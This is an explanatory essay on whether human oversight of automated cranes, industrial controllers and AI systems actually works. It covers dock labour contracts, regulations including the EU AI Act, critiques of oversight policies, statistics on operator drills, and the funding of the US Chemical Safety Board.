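Dock contracts regulate automation mainly to protect jobs. The current *Master Contract* between the employers' group USMX and the International Longshoremen's Association covers the US East and Gulf Coasts from October 2024 to September 2030. It forbids fully automated terminals and equipment, but defines "fully-automated" as "devoid of human interaction". On that definition alone, a crane that needs a person to press a start button might be allowed.

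Stricter terms bar all ports from using remotely operated quay cranes. Terminals may run new stacking cranes remotely, but the operator must control both the vertical and horizontal movement of containers when the crane serves a ship or a truck. When ship and truck work happen at the same time, each machine needs at least one operator. When there is only ship work, the local union and employer negotiate staffing.

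Under the contract, 32 new cranes handling ships and trucks together would need 32 operators, compared with the three desks at Long Beach and ABB's figure of 25 stacking cranes per person. No crane would have to wait for an operator to finish helping another. The terminal would have enough people to drive every crane if the automation failed but the desks still worked. Quay cranes keep their cabins, so a failed remote link could not stop them all, whereas at Maasvlakte II it could.

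These benefits are expensive, and the contract does not guarantee them. An operator with the right to control a crane could spend most of the shift watching "Operator Assisted Technology" do the work. According to an appendix, skilled people can place containers in stacks with two-inch gaps, helped by cameras, sensors and anti-sway controls. The appendix cites no test results and does not address whether they could do it without those aids. The contract requires employers to provide "necessary training", but not regular manual practice.

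The contract requires a terminal to notify the union and negotiate staffing before introducing new technology, with arbitration if they can't agree. The union can later demand an independent audit of whether the technology works as the employer described. A terminal that breaks the rules pays $10,000 a day. The audit could check whether operators can really stop and steer a crane, although the contract does not require that.

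Some of the jobs do not involve control. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* reports that employers agreed to add one job for each semi-automated crane, including cranes already in use. In New Jersey, the new workers will maintain the equipment instead of operating it, and a mechanic in the workshop can't intervene in a lift. Similarly, a federal grant programme for cleaner port equipment funds only equipment that is "human-operated or human-maintained", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Port Automation and Payroll Fraud* (2025), so a driverless vehicle with a mechanic could qualify.

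On the West Coast, employers have kept the right to automate. PMA's *Technology Automation Fact Sheet* (2025) quotes a clause that bars the union from interfering with labour-saving changes, and says the contract offers a pay guarantee and training in return. This is the employers' account, but consistent with staffing at Long Beach.

### When oversight becomes a way to assign blame

| | Does it bind? | Oversight | Fallback | Skill |
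|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 guidance on AI in industrial control | No | A person in the loop for critical actions | Return to ordinary automation or manual operation | Training to check the AI's outputs |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Overseers can understand and override the system | Stop in a safe state | Competent, trained overseers |
| EU machinery law, driverless vehicles | Yes, on new machines from January 2027 | A remote supervisor has a full view and warnings | Stop, or move to a safe position | Not specified for supervisors |
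| IEC 61511 | Indirectly, as good practice | Checks on how often the safety system has to act | A separate safety system | Training in what the safety system does |
| OSHA's process safety rule | Yes | Named operators responsible for shutdown | Written emergency procedures | Refresher at least every three years |
| East and Gulf Coast dock contract | Yes, until September 2030 | One operator per new stacking crane during combined ship and truck work | Quay cranes that people drive on board | "Necessary training" |

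A company could meet all the requirements that apply to it without timing an operator who takes over from a learned controller. The legal scholar Ben Green warned about this kind of gap in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He reviewed 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. He argued that the policies therefore do harm by making a flawed system look safe enough to use and letting the agencies and suppliers behind it shift responsibility to the person overseeing it.

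An operator with little real control can still take the blame for an accident, which protects the company and its technology. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such an operator a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

For example, a terminal owner could appoint a trained remote operator, give that person authority over 25 cranes, and record that a human oversees every lift. If a container then lands on a truck's cab, the log will show that the operator did not press stop, but it may not show that they were working with another crane at the time.

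Green's evidence comes mostly from government decisions, such as whether to release a defendant before trial. Plant operators, by contrast, train for particular emergencies and can see within minutes whether an action has worked. The operator who drained the acid at Philadelphia, for example, met the refinery's target time. So human oversight can work in a plant, but a rule requiring it does not by itself ensure that it will.

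### Testing oversight with drills

Green would require an organisation, before using an algorithm, to show evidence that people can oversee it as planned. For a plant or terminal, this could mean unannounced drills in which the controller fails and someone times the response.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) discusses why it is difficult to test compliance with Article 14 of the EU AI Act. A checklist is cheap, but a company can complete one without having effective oversight. Experiments with real operators are more convincing but expensive, and their results may not hold after the system or the job changes.

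The US nuclear industry shows that regular testing is practical. Licensed reactor operators must pass an operating test every year and periodic written exams. Refineries would find this harder because their equipment is more varied and many lack good simulators, but testing would cost little compared with a major fire.

The number of drills depends on what the company wants to prove. Suppose it relies on HSE's planning figure, that an operator fails one time in ten. If the true failure rate were 10%, the chance of n successful drills in a row would be:

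0.9ⁿ

If operators failed one drill in ten on average, the chance of 29 drills without a failure would be below 5%. A plant with 15 operators could therefore test a claim of at most one failure in ten within a year by drilling each operator twice, as long as nobody failed. With one failure, it would need 46 drills. To support a claim of at most one failure in a hundred, it would need 299 drills without a failure, which few plants could manage for a single scenario. Companies should be wary of relying on operators to fail that rarely.

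The calculation assumes that all operators are equally good, that the drills are independent, and that a drill is as hard as the real emergency. A plant should also report its results for each scenario and shift, since the average could be good even if one night crew always fails.

Regulators should also judge drills by whether operators respond within the time the hazard allows. At Philadelphia, a response quick enough to meet the target for the acid drain could still have been too late for the water pumps. Regulators should ask for new drills after the company retrains the controller or gives operators more equipment to watch. If operators can't respond in time, the company should automate the response or slow the process down, rather than tell them to be more careful, which would only make it easier to blame them.

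### The Chemical Safety Board's uncertain future

Most of the public evidence on why refinery operators lose control comes from the Chemical Safety Board (CSB). The CSB investigates accidents and recommends changes but cannot issue citations (American Society of Safety Professionals, *CSB Secures Full FY26 Funding*, 2026). In late November 2026, it renewed a warning about equipment for shutting off leaks remotely, which the Philadelphia refinery lacked. Bureaucracy Times' *Chemical Safety Board Renews Warning on Industrial Fire Safeguards* (2026) reports that the CSB's related recommendations to the EPA and OSHA had been open for more than two years.

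The future of the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) is in doubt. Congress gave it $14 million for the financial year that ended on 30 September 2026, despite repeated White House proposals to abolish it, according to Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding* (2026). CSB's *Budget Request FY 2027* says the President again proposes to eliminate its funding for 2027. A House bill would provide $8 million, a cut of more than 40%, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Interior, Environment, and Related Agencies Summary*. The House also initially proposed about $8 million for 2026, but the agency received the full $14 million.

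Over the summer, the House and Senate each passed a stopgap bill to keep agencies running into the new financial year. The Congressional Research Service's *Interior, Environment, and Related Agencies* (2026) reports that the House version would last until 4 December and the Senate version until 11 December. Either would assure the CSB of funding for only a few weeks, while its investigations can take years. The Toledo report, for example, came out 21 months after the fire.
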